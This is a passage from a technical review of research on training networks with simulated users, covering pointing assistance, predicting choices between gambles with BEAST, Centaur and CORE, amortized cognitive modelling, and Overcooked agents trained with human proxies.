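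The human-trained network did worse than the simulation-trained one when its training data came from only about seven users, or included fewer than 40 trials from each user. If the second test used all 16 training users, 40 trials each comes to 640 trials, compared with 1,750 from seven users with 250 trials each. This suggests that the network benefits mainly from training on different people, rather than on many trials from each person.

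Matching the simulation with recordings of real people would take little time. A participant needed about an hour for 1,020 trials, so seven people would need roughly two hours in total if the 250 trials cover all four conditions, or seven hours if they cover only one. The simulation took 40 hours of computing, plus the work of building the simulator. Simulation becomes more attractive when designers want to try many layouts, since each new layout would otherwise require new recordings.

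A rule that always picks the sphere nearest to the pointer, with no model of the user, was about as accurate as the simulation-trained network. The network did slightly better early in the movement and the rule slightly better at the end. The network's 88% accuracy therefore doesn't show that it had learned much about people. Knowledge of human movement matters most early on, when the pointer is still far from its target, but even then a crude model can fail. A method that extrapolated the pointer's speed to estimate where it would stop was less accurate than all the others.

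### Helping people while they point

Moon and colleagues then used the networks to assist people in real time. When the system inferred a target, it bent the ray towards that sphere and lit the sphere up, and a click selected it. Both networks made a suggestion only when their confidence exceeded 50%, while the nearest-sphere rule always made one.

Twelve new participants used the wide grid. All three methods made them faster and more accurate than they were without help, and the methods did not differ significantly from one another. When targets are far apart, the nearest one is usually the one the person intends.

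Twenty other participants used the dense grid, where the simulation-trained network cut errors by 71% and time by 35% relative to unaided pointing. Participants also made significantly fewer errors with either network than with the nearest-sphere rule. The two networks did not differ significantly, though a study of this size could miss a small difference.

The networks' advantage over the rule came from withholding doubtful suggestions. They displayed a suggestion 43% of the time, and it was correct for 81% of that time. The rule always displayed a suggestion, which was correct 35% of the time. Multiplying the networks' figures gives the following breakdown.

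| Share of the time with | Networks | Nearest-sphere rule |
|---|---|---|
| A correct suggestion | 35% | 35% |
| A wrong suggestion | 8% | 65% |
| No suggestion | 57% | 0% |

Participants received correct suggestions equally often but wrong ones far less often. They made a similar number of corrective movements and moved the pointer a similar distance with all three methods. Moon and colleagues conclude that the selective suggestions mainly affected when people decided to click.

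Confidence is useful in this way only if it is higher when the network is right. Calibration is a stricter requirement. It means, for example, that 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence should be correct. The network was right on 81% of predictions made with more than 50% confidence, which is compatible with good calibration but does not establish it. Calibration would matter more if the system acted by itself. In a further test, the system clicked automatically when confidence exceeded 90%, and participants became faster without a significant change in errors.

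The comparison also favoured the networks in that the rule could not withhold its choice. A designer could show the nearest sphere only when it is much closer than the next one, or when the pointer slows down. When Moon and colleagues let the rule click automatically after its choice had stayed the same for 300 milliseconds, participants made fewer errors than with the rule alone. Designers might therefore get some of the benefit attributed to the network without using one.

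All the methods identified targets less accurately during live assistance than on the earlier recordings. Moon and colleagues explain that people who received help spent less time near the target, where inference is easiest. An assistant that acts on its inferences changes the behaviour it has to interpret. The simulated users had never received suggestions, so their movements couldn't reflect this change.

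### Too little difference between simulated users

The simulator was better at reproducing how one person varies than how people differ from each other. Moon and colleagues measured the pointer's peak speed. From one block of trials to the next, its standard deviation was 0.018 for a simulated user and 0.025 for a typical person. Between users, the standard deviation was 0.005 in the simulation and 0.035 among people.

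The averages also differed, at 0.179 for simulated users and 0.204 for people. If individual averages follow a bell curve in both groups, the range that contains 95% of simulated users contains only about 17% of people, even though the simulator varied limb size, noise and caution.

Moon and colleagues suggest that people also differ in what they value, how attentive and tired they are, and how they learn. The simulator gave everyone the same penalties for time and effort, so simulated users differed in how much of a hurry they were in only through the penalty for a wrong click. Drawing the time and effort penalties at random for each user would be an easy extension and might produce more of the missing variety. Simulating fatigue and learning would require users who change over the session.

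The network probably still worked on real people because it interpreted each movement separately. Individual simulated movements varied much more than the simulated users' averages, so a fast person's movement could still resemble some training examples. The direction of a movement and the place where it slows down also reveal the target at almost any speed. The narrow range of simulated users would have been a bigger problem for a network that inferred what kind of person was pointing.

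Average accuracy could still hide people for whom the network works badly. The participants in all three studies were right-handed and aged 18 to 45, with normal or corrected vision. People with a tremor, who might benefit most from help with pointing, would be a harder test. A tremor is rhythmic, but the simulator's random errors are not, so increasing the noise would not reproduce it.

### Inferring traits instead of targets

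Moon, Oulasvirta and Lee (2023), in *Amortized Inference with User Simulations*, had earlier trained networks on simulated users to estimate a person's traits rather than their target in menu selection, mouse pointing and touchscreen typing. Fitting a simulated user to one person had previously taken hours or days of computing. For pointing and typing, the network combined several trials by the same user regardless of their order, as ToMnet's character net does.

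They also tested the effect of changing the training population. One population spread the simulated users' traits evenly over a range, while the other was based on values from the literature. The *Supplementary Material for "Amortized Inference with User Simulations"* reports how well the networks recovered simulated users' traits, measured by R², where 1 is perfect. The table shows the traits whose recovery worsened most.

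| Trait, and the population tested | Trained on the same population | Trained on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Menu trait $p_{\text{rec}}$, even spread | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Menu trait $p_{\text{sem}}$, even spread | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Pointing trait $T_{h,\max}$, even spread | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Pointing trait $c_\sigma$, literature values | 0.61 | 0.45 |

For menu selection, the network trained on evenly spread users performed almost as well when tested on users based on the literature. Performance dropped much more when the network was trained on literature-based users and tested on evenly spread ones. Training on a broad population seems safer when designers don't know which users to expect, although the last row shows that it also has a drawback.

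Real people's traits aren't labeled, so Moon, Oulasvirta and Lee could only check whether simulated users with the inferred traits behaved like those people. Their average typing speed was off by 1.1 words per minute after training on the even spread and by 1.8 after training on literature values, compared with 6.8 for the baseline. But the baseline better matched the number of times people pressed backspace, with an error of 0.8 compared with about 2 for both networks.

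Some methods depend even more on having the right model. In *Amortised Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation for User Models of Pointing*, Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues (2023) trained a program on simulated users to choose the trials that reveal most about a person's traits. They explicitly assume that the model, with the right settings, will describe any real user accurately, and so that there is no structural mismatch. They also note that even if this assumption holds, errors in eye movement may be hard to tell apart from errors in perception.

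### A simulator fitted to five people

More recent work has put a small amount of human data into the simulator instead of using it to fine-tune the network. In *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models*, Liao, Belo and colleagues (2025) wanted to adapt the key size of a virtual keyboard to each user. Larger keys are easier to hit but farther apart. Their program sets a key size, measures speed and accuracy while the user types a sentence or two, and then tries another size.

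The program trained on simulated typists, each with six settings that governed how fast they moved and how widely their touches scattered. Liao and colleagues estimated the range of these settings from five people and tested the program on twelve others. Another method used the same five people's recordings directly. People typed better with the simulation-trained program than with this method in the second and third of ten rounds, and better than with a third method in the third round. Over all rounds, the methods did not differ significantly. The five people's data were more useful for setting up a simulator than as direct examples, at least early on. The methods also differed in other ways, so the result doesn't show how much is lost by training on simulated people instead of real ones.

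The program includes a check for users who differ from the synthetic typists. After each round it calculates a p-value, the probability that a synthetic typist's result would deviate at least as far from the prediction. If the average p-value $\bar p$ falls below 0.1, the program gives some weight to a standard method that has no knowledge of synthetic typists:

$$\lambda=\frac{0.1-\bar p}{0.1}$$

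This weight stayed between about 0.3 and 0.5 for a few participants, whom Liao and colleagues consider well modelled, and rose to between 0.7 and 1 for a few others. Most participants fell in between.

By this measure, even the well-modelled participants were unusual compared with the synthetic population. A weight of 0.3 to 0.5 corresponds to an average p-value of 0.05 to 0.07, whereas someone who typed exactly like that population would average about 0.5. Either the real typists differed considerably from the synthetic ones, or the check underestimated how much synthetic typists vary. The weights also tended to rise over the session, perhaps partly because people improve with practice and the synthetic typists did not.

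### Why pointing favours transfer

The pointing experiment avoided many of the difficulties of inferring what a customer in a shop wants. The assigned target lit up in blue, so participants had no reason to change their minds and could not be mistaken about where it was. Moon and colleagues also drew the targets with equal frequency in both the simulation and the experiment, so the network was tested on the same mix of goals it was trained on. In a real menu, people choose some commands far more often than others, and a network trained on equal frequencies would start from the wrong probabilities.

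The simulated users also had largely the same incentives as the participants. Participants were told to be quick and accurate, and the simulated users were rewarded for correct clicks and penalised for delay. It is reasonable to assume that people's practised arm movements are near-optimal under such an instruction. The body also limits how far they can depart from this, because no one can move an arm faster than their muscles allow, whatever they want or believe.

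Physical limits help less when people have to imagine part of the action. In *Point & Grasp* (Luo, Moon and colleagues, 2026), users select a distant object by pointing at it while shaping the hand as if to pick it up. Luo and colleagues used recordings of 19 people, not simulated hands, to train the part of the system that interprets hand shapes. They needed new recordings because existing data covered real grasps within reach. When the object was out of reach, most hand joints were 1.5 to 3 centimetres from their positions in a grasp within reach. Without an object to touch, the hand can take shapes that a simulation of physical grasping might never produce.

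Each pointing trial also lasted only one to two seconds, or about 20 to 40 of the simulated user's decisions, so small errors in the model had little time to build up. The pointer had to end up on the target, so even a network with a poor model of the user would receive a strong clue before the click. By contrast, a shopper may walk past many products she does not want, and her last purchase may be only weak evidence of what she will buy next.

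Finally, the candidate targets were few and visible, and the simulator used the same grids as the experiment, with separately trained simulated users for the dense and wide layouts. The network also received the start time of each movement. Moon and colleagues note that a real application would have to detect when a movement starts and would need training on many different layouts.

Researchers could relax these conditions one at a time and still keep a reliable label. For example, they could describe the target to participants instead of lighting it up. Participants would then search, hesitate and sometimes head for the wrong object first. The simulated users always knew their target, so a network trained on them would probably treat people's searching movements as aiming. Moon and colleagues list visual search among the features future simulators should include.

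## Choices between gambles: simulated deciders first, a little human data second

The designers of the pointing simulator could add visual search and fatigue by hand because they knew these were missing. Fine-tuning the network on recordings of people can also correct for differences that nobody has identified. Researchers have studied this kind of fine-tuning closely with choices between gambles. The task is much simpler than a trip through a shop, but psychologists have spent decades modelling how people do it, and their models can produce as many choices as a network needs.

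### What fine-tuning changes in a network

Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, begin with a psychological model $f$, a program that takes the description $x$ of a choice and calculates what share of people will pick each option. They run it on a large number of problems, most of which no person has ever faced, and train a network $g_\theta$ to reproduce the answers. Then they continue training on the few problems for which they know the share $h$ of people who really chose each option. With squared error as the measure of fit, the two stages are

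$$\min_\theta\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{simulated}}\big(g_\theta(x_i)-f(x_i)\big)^2\quad\text{and then}\quad \min_\theta\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{human}}\big(g_\theta(x_i)-h_i\big)^2$$

Training on human data starts from the weights learned from simulated deciders, but its objective no longer uses the psychological model. How much of that model the network retains depends on how far this training moves the weights.

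Adjusting all the weights lets the network fit the widest range of behaviour, including behaviour that the simulation never contained. With few human examples, it may fit chance features of those examples (overfitting) or lose what it learned in simulation about situations they do not cover (forgetting). Bourgin and colleagues guarded against forgetting by lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, from 0.001 for the simulated choices to 0.000001 for the human ones.

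Adjusting only a few layers, or small added ones, leaves fewer numbers to fit. A common method adds an adapter to a weight matrix $W$:

$$W'=W+BA$$

$W$ stays fixed, and training changes only $B$ and $A$. If $W$ is a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and the adapter has rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together contain 16,000 numbers, compared with a million in $W$. Removing the adapter restores the old network. However, frozen layers pass on only the kinds of information that were useful in simulation. If simulated shoppers never hesitated, those layers may discard a real customer's hesitation, and later layers cannot recover it.

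With an observer like ToMnet, researchers could also freeze every weight and fit only the character embedding to one person's recorded actions:

$$\hat e=\arg\min_e\;-\sum_t\log\hat\pi(a_t\mid x_t,e)$$

Fitting an embedding of two or eight numbers takes little data, and the frozen network keeps what it learned in training. But fitting can only find behaviour that the network can already predict. For example, one embedding might represent a preference for the vegetarian café and another a preference for the donut store, with none for the diner who sets out for the café but gives in at the donut store. Embeddings outside the range of the simulated agents may produce new behaviour, but nothing in training made that behaviour resemble people's. Fitting the embedding therefore suits a frequency mismatch better than a structural one.

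### A psychological model as the source of choices

Bourgin and colleagues took their simulated choices from BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), a model that had already predicted human choices well in a public competition. According to BEAST, a person prefers gamble A to gamble B if

$$[\text{BEV}_A-\text{BEV}_B]+[\text{ST}_A-\text{ST}_B]+e>0$$

BEV is the best estimate of a gamble's average payoff, ST combines several rougher ways of imagining what might happen, and $e$ is random error. Suppose A pays 16 points for certain, and B has a 60% chance of paying 1 point, a 10% chance each of paying 44 or 48, and a 20% chance of paying 50. B has the higher average, at 19.8 points. Someone who imagines the worst outcome compares 16 with 1 and leans towards A. Someone who treats all four outcomes of B as equally likely expects almost 36 points and leans towards B. Someone who wants to avoid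 regret leans towards A, which turns out better 60% of the time. BEAST combines these tendencies to predict what share of people will choose each gamble.

The choice of theory affects accuracy. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019) compared BEAST with older theories on 48 problems in which participants received no feedback. BEAST's typical error (the square root of its mean squared error) was 10 percentage points. The best version of prospect theory, the standard account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, had an error of 14 points. Plonsky and colleagues then gave each theory's predictions to a machine-learning program trained on 182 human problems. The errors fell only to 9.6 and 13.8 points, so this amount of human data did not make up for the weaker theory. Bourgin and colleagues left open whether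 a simpler theory would be enough for pretraining, and this result suggests that using one would reduce accuracy.

BEAST's simulated deciders also contain human data already, because its developers fitted its settings to people's choices.

### How much human data the simulation replaced

The researchers generated about 100,000 problems in the format of the 2015 competition and 85,000 in the format of the 2018 one, with BEAST's predictions as the answers. The human training sets contained only 90 and 210 problems, respectively. The table gives typical errors in percentage points, calculated from the published mean squared errors.

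| Predictor | 2015 competition | 2018 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network without simulated choices | 27.2 | not reported |
| BEAST | 9.9 | 8.4 |
| Competition winner | 9.4 | 7.5 |
| Network trained on BEAST's choices, then fine-tuned | 7.3 | 6.9 |

The gap between 27.2 and 7.3 somewhat exaggerates the benefit of pretraining, because the weaker network came from an earlier study and had a different design. The test sets were also small, and Bourgin and colleagues showed that BEAST's score varied considerably between random samples of 210 problems.

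They therefore collected a much larger data set, choices13k, from workers on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. It contains 242,879 judgements on 13,006 problems. They held back a fifth of the problems for testing and trained the same network on increasing shares of the rest, with and without BEAST's choices.

| Human problems used for training | Human data only | BEAST's choices first |
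|---|---|---|
| 1%, about 100 | 19.7 | 12.6 |
| 4%, about 400 | 14.1 | 11.7 |
| 100%, about 10,400 | 9.7 | 9.7 |

Pretraining made a large difference with human data on a hundred problems and almost none with data on ten thousand. Similarly, in the pointing study, training on people caught up with training on simulations once there were enough people. With all the human data, the pretrained gambling network still reached its final accuracy in fewer rounds of training.

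Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from the table. The observed shares are imprecise because an average of 16 people answered each problem. On a problem that divides people evenly, chance alone would shift the observed share by about 6 points if each person chose at random on each of five trials, and by about 12 if each person stuck to one option. The final error of 9.7 points may therefore be mostly noise. Bourgin and colleagues also drew the human problems from the simulated set, so the pretrained network had already learned BEAST's answers to the test problems, an advantage that an observer in an unfamiliar shop would not have.

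### Laboratory participants and online workers

Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, tested whether networks trained on one set of human choices between gambles could predict the choices in another. The 2015 competition data came from participants in university laboratories, and choices13k, with about ten thousand problems, came from online workers. The table again gives typical errors in percentage points.

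| Predictor | Laboratory participants | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 9.9 | 15.9 |
| BEAST's choices, then laboratory choices | 7.3 | 16.6 |
| BEAST's choices, then online choices | 11.7 | 10.0 |
| Online choices only | 13.9 | 11.4 |
| Laboratory network with added guessing and noise | 12.0 | 12.4 |

Fine-tuning on laboratory choices improved predictions for laboratory participants but slightly worsened predictions for online workers. A network fine-tuned on thousands of online problems predicted laboratory participants less accurately than BEAST did without fine-tuning. Pretraining still helped, since the network that started with BEAST's choices predicted laboratory participants more accurately than the one trained only on online choices.

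Online workers' choices were closer to an even split. The clearest cases are problems in which one gamble is at least as likely as the other to pay any given amount or more. In most of these problems, between 84 and 100% of laboratory choices went to the better gamble, compared with 62 to 97% of online choices. Thomas and colleagues reproduced much of the difference with two numbers. They assumed that 28% of online workers guess and that the others decide like laboratory participants but less consistently:

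$$p_{\text{online}}=0.28\times 0.5+0.72\times\sigma\big(0.62\,\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{lab}})\big)$$

Here logit converts a probability into log-odds and $\sigma$ converts it back. If 95% of laboratory participants would choose a gamble, the formula predicts that 76% of online workers would. This adjustment cut the laboratory network's error on online workers from 16.6 to 12.4 points. The online experiment also had fewer rounds per problem and presented feedback differently, so the improvement does not prove that 28% of online workers were guessing.

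Whether BEAST does worse than a network trained on human data therefore depends on which people supplied the data. Compared with a network trained on online workers, BEAST is 4.5 points worse at predicting other online workers but 4 points better at predicting laboratory participants. Fine-tuning an observer on volunteers from an online platform may make it less accurate for the customers of a real shop.

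### Centaur: a language model in place of a simulator

Recent work has replaced the psychological model with a large language model, which is first trained on text instead of simulated choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on written transcripts of 160 psychological experiments. The transcripts contain more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. The researchers used rank-8 adapters, which added 0.15% to the model's parameters. During training, they counted only errors in predicting the participants' responses.

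The table gives the probability that each model typically assigned to a person's actual response, calculated from the published losses.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in known experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Known task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options, where similar tasks had two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
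| Logical reasoning, absent from training | 19% | 15% | none available |

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on a task like an observer's, in which participants predicted either other people's moves in economic games or the moves of an artificial agent with matching statistics. People in the original study predicted the human moves better, and so did Centaur, with 64% accuracy on people and 35% on the artificial agent. This suggests that expectations about how people behave can fail on artificial agents, even when the agents' statistics match.

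Few laboratories could collect another 10 million choices, so it matters whether Centaur needed that many. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, fine-tuned fourteen smaller language models on the same transcripts. A model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur when its adapters had rank 32. They also trained on a sixteenth of the data and repeatedly doubled it, keeping all 160 experiments represented. For a 14-billion-parameter model, successive doublings reduced the loss by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008 nats. Fine-tuning as a whole reduced the loss by 0.188 nats on average, so more participants of the same kind would add little.

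All fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning on the experiments used in training, but only three did so on 18 new experiments. The advantage of larger models had nearly disappeared on the training experiments but was clear on the new ones. When collecting human data for an observer, recording new situations would probably help more than recording more people in the same situation.

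### Can Centaur stand in for people?

If Centaur behaved like a person, researchers could use it to generate the simulated people used to train an observer. But critics question how it makes its predictions and how it behaves when it acts alone.

Someone who has pressed J ten times will often press it again, whatever the task, so a model might predict the next choice from past choices alone. Liu and Ding (2026) tested this in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* by removing parts of the transcripts in four tasks. Centaur still predicted people better than the specialised psychological models in all four tasks when it was given no instructions, or a false instruction always to choose J. It did so in two tasks when given only the sequence of past choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues. But it predicted best with the full transcript, so it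 must also have used some of the other information.

The broader test by Oh and Gobet suggests the opposite. They kept the transcripts' format but replaced what participants saw and the feedback they received with placeholders. Their own fine-tuned models then lost 76% of what they had learned and fell below chance, which wouldn't be explained by the models relying on past choices alone. The results may differ because Liu and Ding picked the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, interviewed for Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, thinks Liu and Ding have shifted the burden of proof without refuting the approach.

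Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than producing a plausible series of choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, illustrate this with a task in which one option pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 50 trials, the two swap. A program that predicts "same as last time" is right on most trials, because people rarely switch. When the program makes its own choices, it keeps choosing the option that used to pay off more often. Some runs of Centaur also failed to switch.

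In another task, people explore unfamiliar options more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur earned about as many points as people in this task and explored about as much. Namazova and colleagues found that it did not explore more when it had more choices left. An observer trained on such simulated players could learn the wrong reason for exploration, even if the players' total scores resembled people's.

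A smaller model may be a better source of simulated people. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) presents CORE, a model built from familiar psychological principles, such as memory that fades and learning from prediction errors, and fitted to 7 million choices from 137 experiments. CORE predicted new sessions better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies, though its newer training data may explain part of its lead. When CORE made its own choices, it reproduced 50 of 67 effects that the original studies had found in people. It did best on exploration (11 of 11) and worst on language and social judgement (7 of 12). CORE comes closer to the usable model of human behaviour that, according to Ho and Griffiths, engineers wanted from psychologists, but it handles only button presses and contains no information about the world outside the experiments.

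### Theories found on simulated choices

An imperfect simulator can still be useful if researchers need only part of its behaviour to be right. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) used Centaur to search for theories of how people choose between two products, each with up to five ratings of differing reliability. In each of 25 cycles, language-model agents designed experiments to separate two competing theories, collected choices from Centaur rather than from people, judged which theory fitted those choices better and rewrote the weaker one.

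The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with people. The typical errors below are again in percentage points.

| Theory | Error on human choices |
|---|---|
| Best theory found on Centaur | 14.5 |
| Other final theory found on Centaur | 18.4 |
| Both theories found with human participants | 13.4 |
| Choose by the most reliable rating that differs | 33.2 |
| Choose the product that wins on more ratings | 40.1 |

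According to the best theory found on Centaur, people check the most reliable rating first and stop if the difference is large compared with the others. If no rating decides the choice, they add up all the differences, weighted by reliability. This theory predicted people almost as well as the theories found with human participants, which had an advantage because the loop had derived them from these same ten experiments.

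Jagadish and colleagues attribute the success to how little Centaur had to get right. It only had to differ from the weaker theory in the same direction as people would, without reproducing the exact share of people who would choose each product. The task also resembled one from Centaur's training and gave no feedback, so choices did not depend on earlier outcomes, as they did in the task where Centaur failed to switch. The two simple rules were easy to beat because both ignore how much better one product is on a given rating. The method was run only once, on one task, so it is unclear how often it would succeed.

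A similar approach might work for observers. Researchers could simulate several kinds of planner, such as shoppers who give in to temptation and shoppers who forget things, then use their scarce human data to find out which kinds real customers resemble.

### One network for many cognitive models

The networks considered so far in this section learn to predict choices. Other networks work backwards from choices and response times to the process that produced them. Many of the psychological models behind them treat a decision as evidence $x$ that accumulates until it reaches one of two thresholds, 0 or $a$:

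$$dx=v\,dt+dW$$

The drift $v$ is the speed at which evidence for one option builds up, and $dW$ is random noise. People with a low drift decide slowly and make many errors, while those with a high threshold $a$ decide slowly but make few. A network can therefore use a series of responses to estimate how cautious someone is and how easily they tell the options apart.

Previously, each variant of such a model needed its own network. In *CogFormer*, Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) trained one network on many variants from three families of models. On simulated data, its estimation errors were within about 15% of those of networks trained for a single variant. In their follow-up, *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026), about a day of training on 192 million simulated data sets was enough to cover more than 14.6 billion variants.

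The researchers also used the larger network to analyse human data. They checked whether simulated people with the estimated values responded like the real ones, as Moon, Oulasvirta and Lee did with typists.

| Task | Participants | Average error in response times |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether statements are true | 72 | 110 ms |
| Naming the ink colour of a word | 149 | 15 ms |
| Judging an orientation | 12 | 34 ms |

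The simulated people also broadly reproduced the participants' choices and the effects of the experimental conditions. Most of the remaining error was in slow responses. Huang and colleagues point out that this error may come from the psychological models rather than the network, since even accurate estimates for a wrong model give wrong predictions.

They also compared two ways of extending the network. Further training on 12.8 million simulations from a new family, about 7% of the original number, left its accuracy on the old families almost unchanged. Its typical error on the new family was 0.134, compared with 0.076 for networks trained only for that family. For another new model, they froze the part of the network that summarises the data and trained only a new output stage. This worked about as well as training a summary from scratch, but they warn that it could fail for a model that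 depends on details the frozen part has discarded, such as the very slowest responses. Replaying old simulations during further training can reduce forgetting. This is easier with simulations than with recordings of people, because a simulator can produce more data on demand.

In both cases, the extra training data came only from new simulated deciders. Fine-tuning these networks on people would require labels that do not exist.

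The simulated data also included some stray responses, to prepare the network for lapses of attention. Their share averaged about 2% and almost never came near 28%, the share of online workers who Thomas and colleagues inferred were guessing. The network might treat a worker who guesses throughout as someone who cannot tell the options apart.

### Choices, goals and beliefs

In the gambling experiments, the researchers usually knew roughly what participants wanted because they paid them according to their winnings, so the networks did not have to infer a goal. Bourgin and colleagues' network predicted the share of a group that would choose each gamble, so it did not model individuals either.

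Choices alone also don't show whether a person's values or beliefs led to them. Suppose someone can have 50 points for certain or a 50% chance of 120. The gamble is worth 60 on average, but she takes the certain 50. She may value the last 60 points less than the first 60. Or she may suspect that her real chance of winning is only 40%, which would make the gamble worth 48. A network can predict her choice correctly under either explanation. An assistant meant to help her would need to know which is right, because evidence that the chance really is 50% would matter only if she doubts it.

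Prospect theory and similar accounts assume that people understand and believe the odds they are told. Plonsky and colleagues question this, partly because seeing the outcomes of earlier gambles strongly affects later choices, even though those outcomes add no information for someone who trusts the stated odds. BEAST was built on this research, and its better predictions are indirect evidence that disbelief or misunderstanding affects people's choices. Researchers could test this more directly by asking participants what odds they expect, or by letting some of them inspect how the computer draws the outcomes.

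Fine-tuning a theory-of-mind network on recorded actions would have the same problem. Its predictions of human actions would probably improve, but the recordings would contain no labels for its goal and belief outputs. If those outputs share layers with the action output, fine-tuning would change them without any check on whether they had become more accurate. If the shared layers stay frozen, the goal and belief outputs would keep the simulator's assumptions about what people want and know. Shah and colleagues' best predictor of actions inferred rewards that were nearly useless, so a better action score would not show that the goal and belief outputs were accurate.

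Some human data with known goals or beliefs would provide such a check. Researchers could assign goals, as in the pointing study, or control what participants learn, as with the beeps in the rescue game. The gambling results suggest that a few hundred examples can improve a well-pretrained network's predictions of choices, but nobody has shown that so few can correct its inferences about goals or beliefs.

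## Cooking together: agents trained with simulated partners meet human players

Unlike a network that only predicts choices between gambles, an assistant interacts with the people it predicts, so its mistakes affect what they do next. Much of the research on such assistants uses Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. In the simplified research version, the players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. At each step a player can move in one of four directions, wait, or interact with the object in front of them. Both players see the whole kitchen and receive the same points.

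The agents in these experiments learn to play well with a partner, but most of them don't explicitly predict what the partner wants, believes or will do next, so their scores are only indirect evidence about theory-of-mind networks. A team may score well because the agent anticipated the person, because the person worked around the agent, or because the agent did most of the cooking.

### Training with copies or with a human proxy

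Agents that train against copies of themselves have beaten human experts at Go and other competitive games. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argue that this success should not carry over to cooperation. An agent gains when its opponent in a two-player contest makes a mistake, but when a partner makes one, both lose, and they lose more if the agent had relied on the partner to play perfectly.

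To test this, the researchers trained three kinds of agent in each of five kitchens. The first practised with copies of itself (self-play), the second with a population of three agents that trained together, and the third with a human proxy, a small network that imitates recorded human play. The researchers had only 12 to 17 recordings of human pairs per kitchen, so they fitted the training proxy to half of these and a separate test proxy to the other half. The third agent started with self-play and switched to the proxy gradually, because agents that began with a competent proxy tended to leave all the work to it.

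Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the test proxy. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited beside it while its partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents would only go round in one direction and kept colliding with anyone coming the other way. The agent trained with a proxy used both pots and often gave way.

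Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one kind of agent. The proxy-trained agent earned more than both others in three kitchens and about as much as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant (p = .01 against self-play, p < .01 against the population) but was smaller than in the tests with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues had removed 41 games from this analysis, including many in which participants mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite significant (p = .06).

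The effect was probably weaker because people adapt. In the smallest kitchen, the self-play agent always carried soup along the same route, even with someone standing in the way, and participants learned to step aside. A proxy that imitates recordings cannot learn to do this during a game. Tests with proxies may therefore exaggerate how much a rigid agent hurts performance, but using human players instead may hide how much of the adjustment they had to make.

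The researchers also checked how well each agent's own policy predicted the human participants' moves. This matters because an agent trained with copies of itself has in effect learned to play with someone who acts as it does. The self-play and population agents predicted the moves poorly, and the proxies predicted them decently. Laidlaw and Dragan's population of imperfect policies, built without human recordings, predicted Overcooked players about as well as imitation did.

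### Why proxies cover little of human play

A proxy reproduces only some of the many styles of play in the recordings. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) described each game by the player's share of the onions put in pots and the player's share of the deliveries. Human games varied widely on both measures, while the proxies' games covered only part of that range.

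This is unsurprising given how the proxies were designed. If half the recorded players go round the ring clockwise and half anticlockwise, a network that is given only the current state learns that both directions are about equally likely. It may then change direction at every step, which neither group of players did. Carroll and colleagues' proxies sometimes got stuck, so the researchers made them take a random action after three steps in the same place.

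Testing with a proxy can therefore miss differences between agents that matter when they play with people. Yu and colleagues compared their method with MEP, which trains a population of partners and rewards them for behaving differently from one another. In Counter Circuit, a kitchen built around a central counter, the two methods scored almost the same with the proxy, at 107 and 109 points. With people in the proxy's place, the new method scored 158 and MEP 137, a gap of about one soup per game. The agent trained with the new method passed onions across the counter more often, which saves the walk around it.

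Their method addresses a weakness of simulated populations. Agents trained to score points may differ in route and skill, but they all have the same goal. In one of the new kitchens, onion soup and tomato soup are worth the same and a mixture is worth nothing, but the tomatoes are farther away. Every agent in an ordinary simulated population learned to cook only onions. When a person started a tomato soup, an agent trained with that population added onions and ruined it.

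Yu and colleagues therefore gave each simulated partner a hidden reward, with random values for events such as picking up a dish or putting an onion in a pot. For each onion it placed, a partner might gain 10 points, lose 10, or get none. They trained 36 such partners, kept the 18 that differed most, and added 18 from an ordinary population. They also prove that any fixed way of playing is a best response under some hidden reward. They use this freedom, which Armstrong and Mindermann identified as a problem for inferring rewards, to generate behaviour. But the random values cover only events the programmers listed, and the proof doesn't apply to people who adapt to their partner.

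The new agent scored 278 points with a scripted partner that only placed tomatoes, while the older methods scored between 16 and 23. With people, its advantage depended on the kitchen. Sixty volunteers, twelve per kitchen, played with agents that the researchers had slowed to roughly human speed. In the tomato kitchen, the new agent added a tomato to a pot already holding tomatoes an average of 1.4 times per game, and the others never did. It still scored no higher than they did, partly because many people cooked onions instead. In a kitchen with three pots and three recipes, it scored 383 points, while the others scored at most 324.

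### A generator of partners, steered by a few human games

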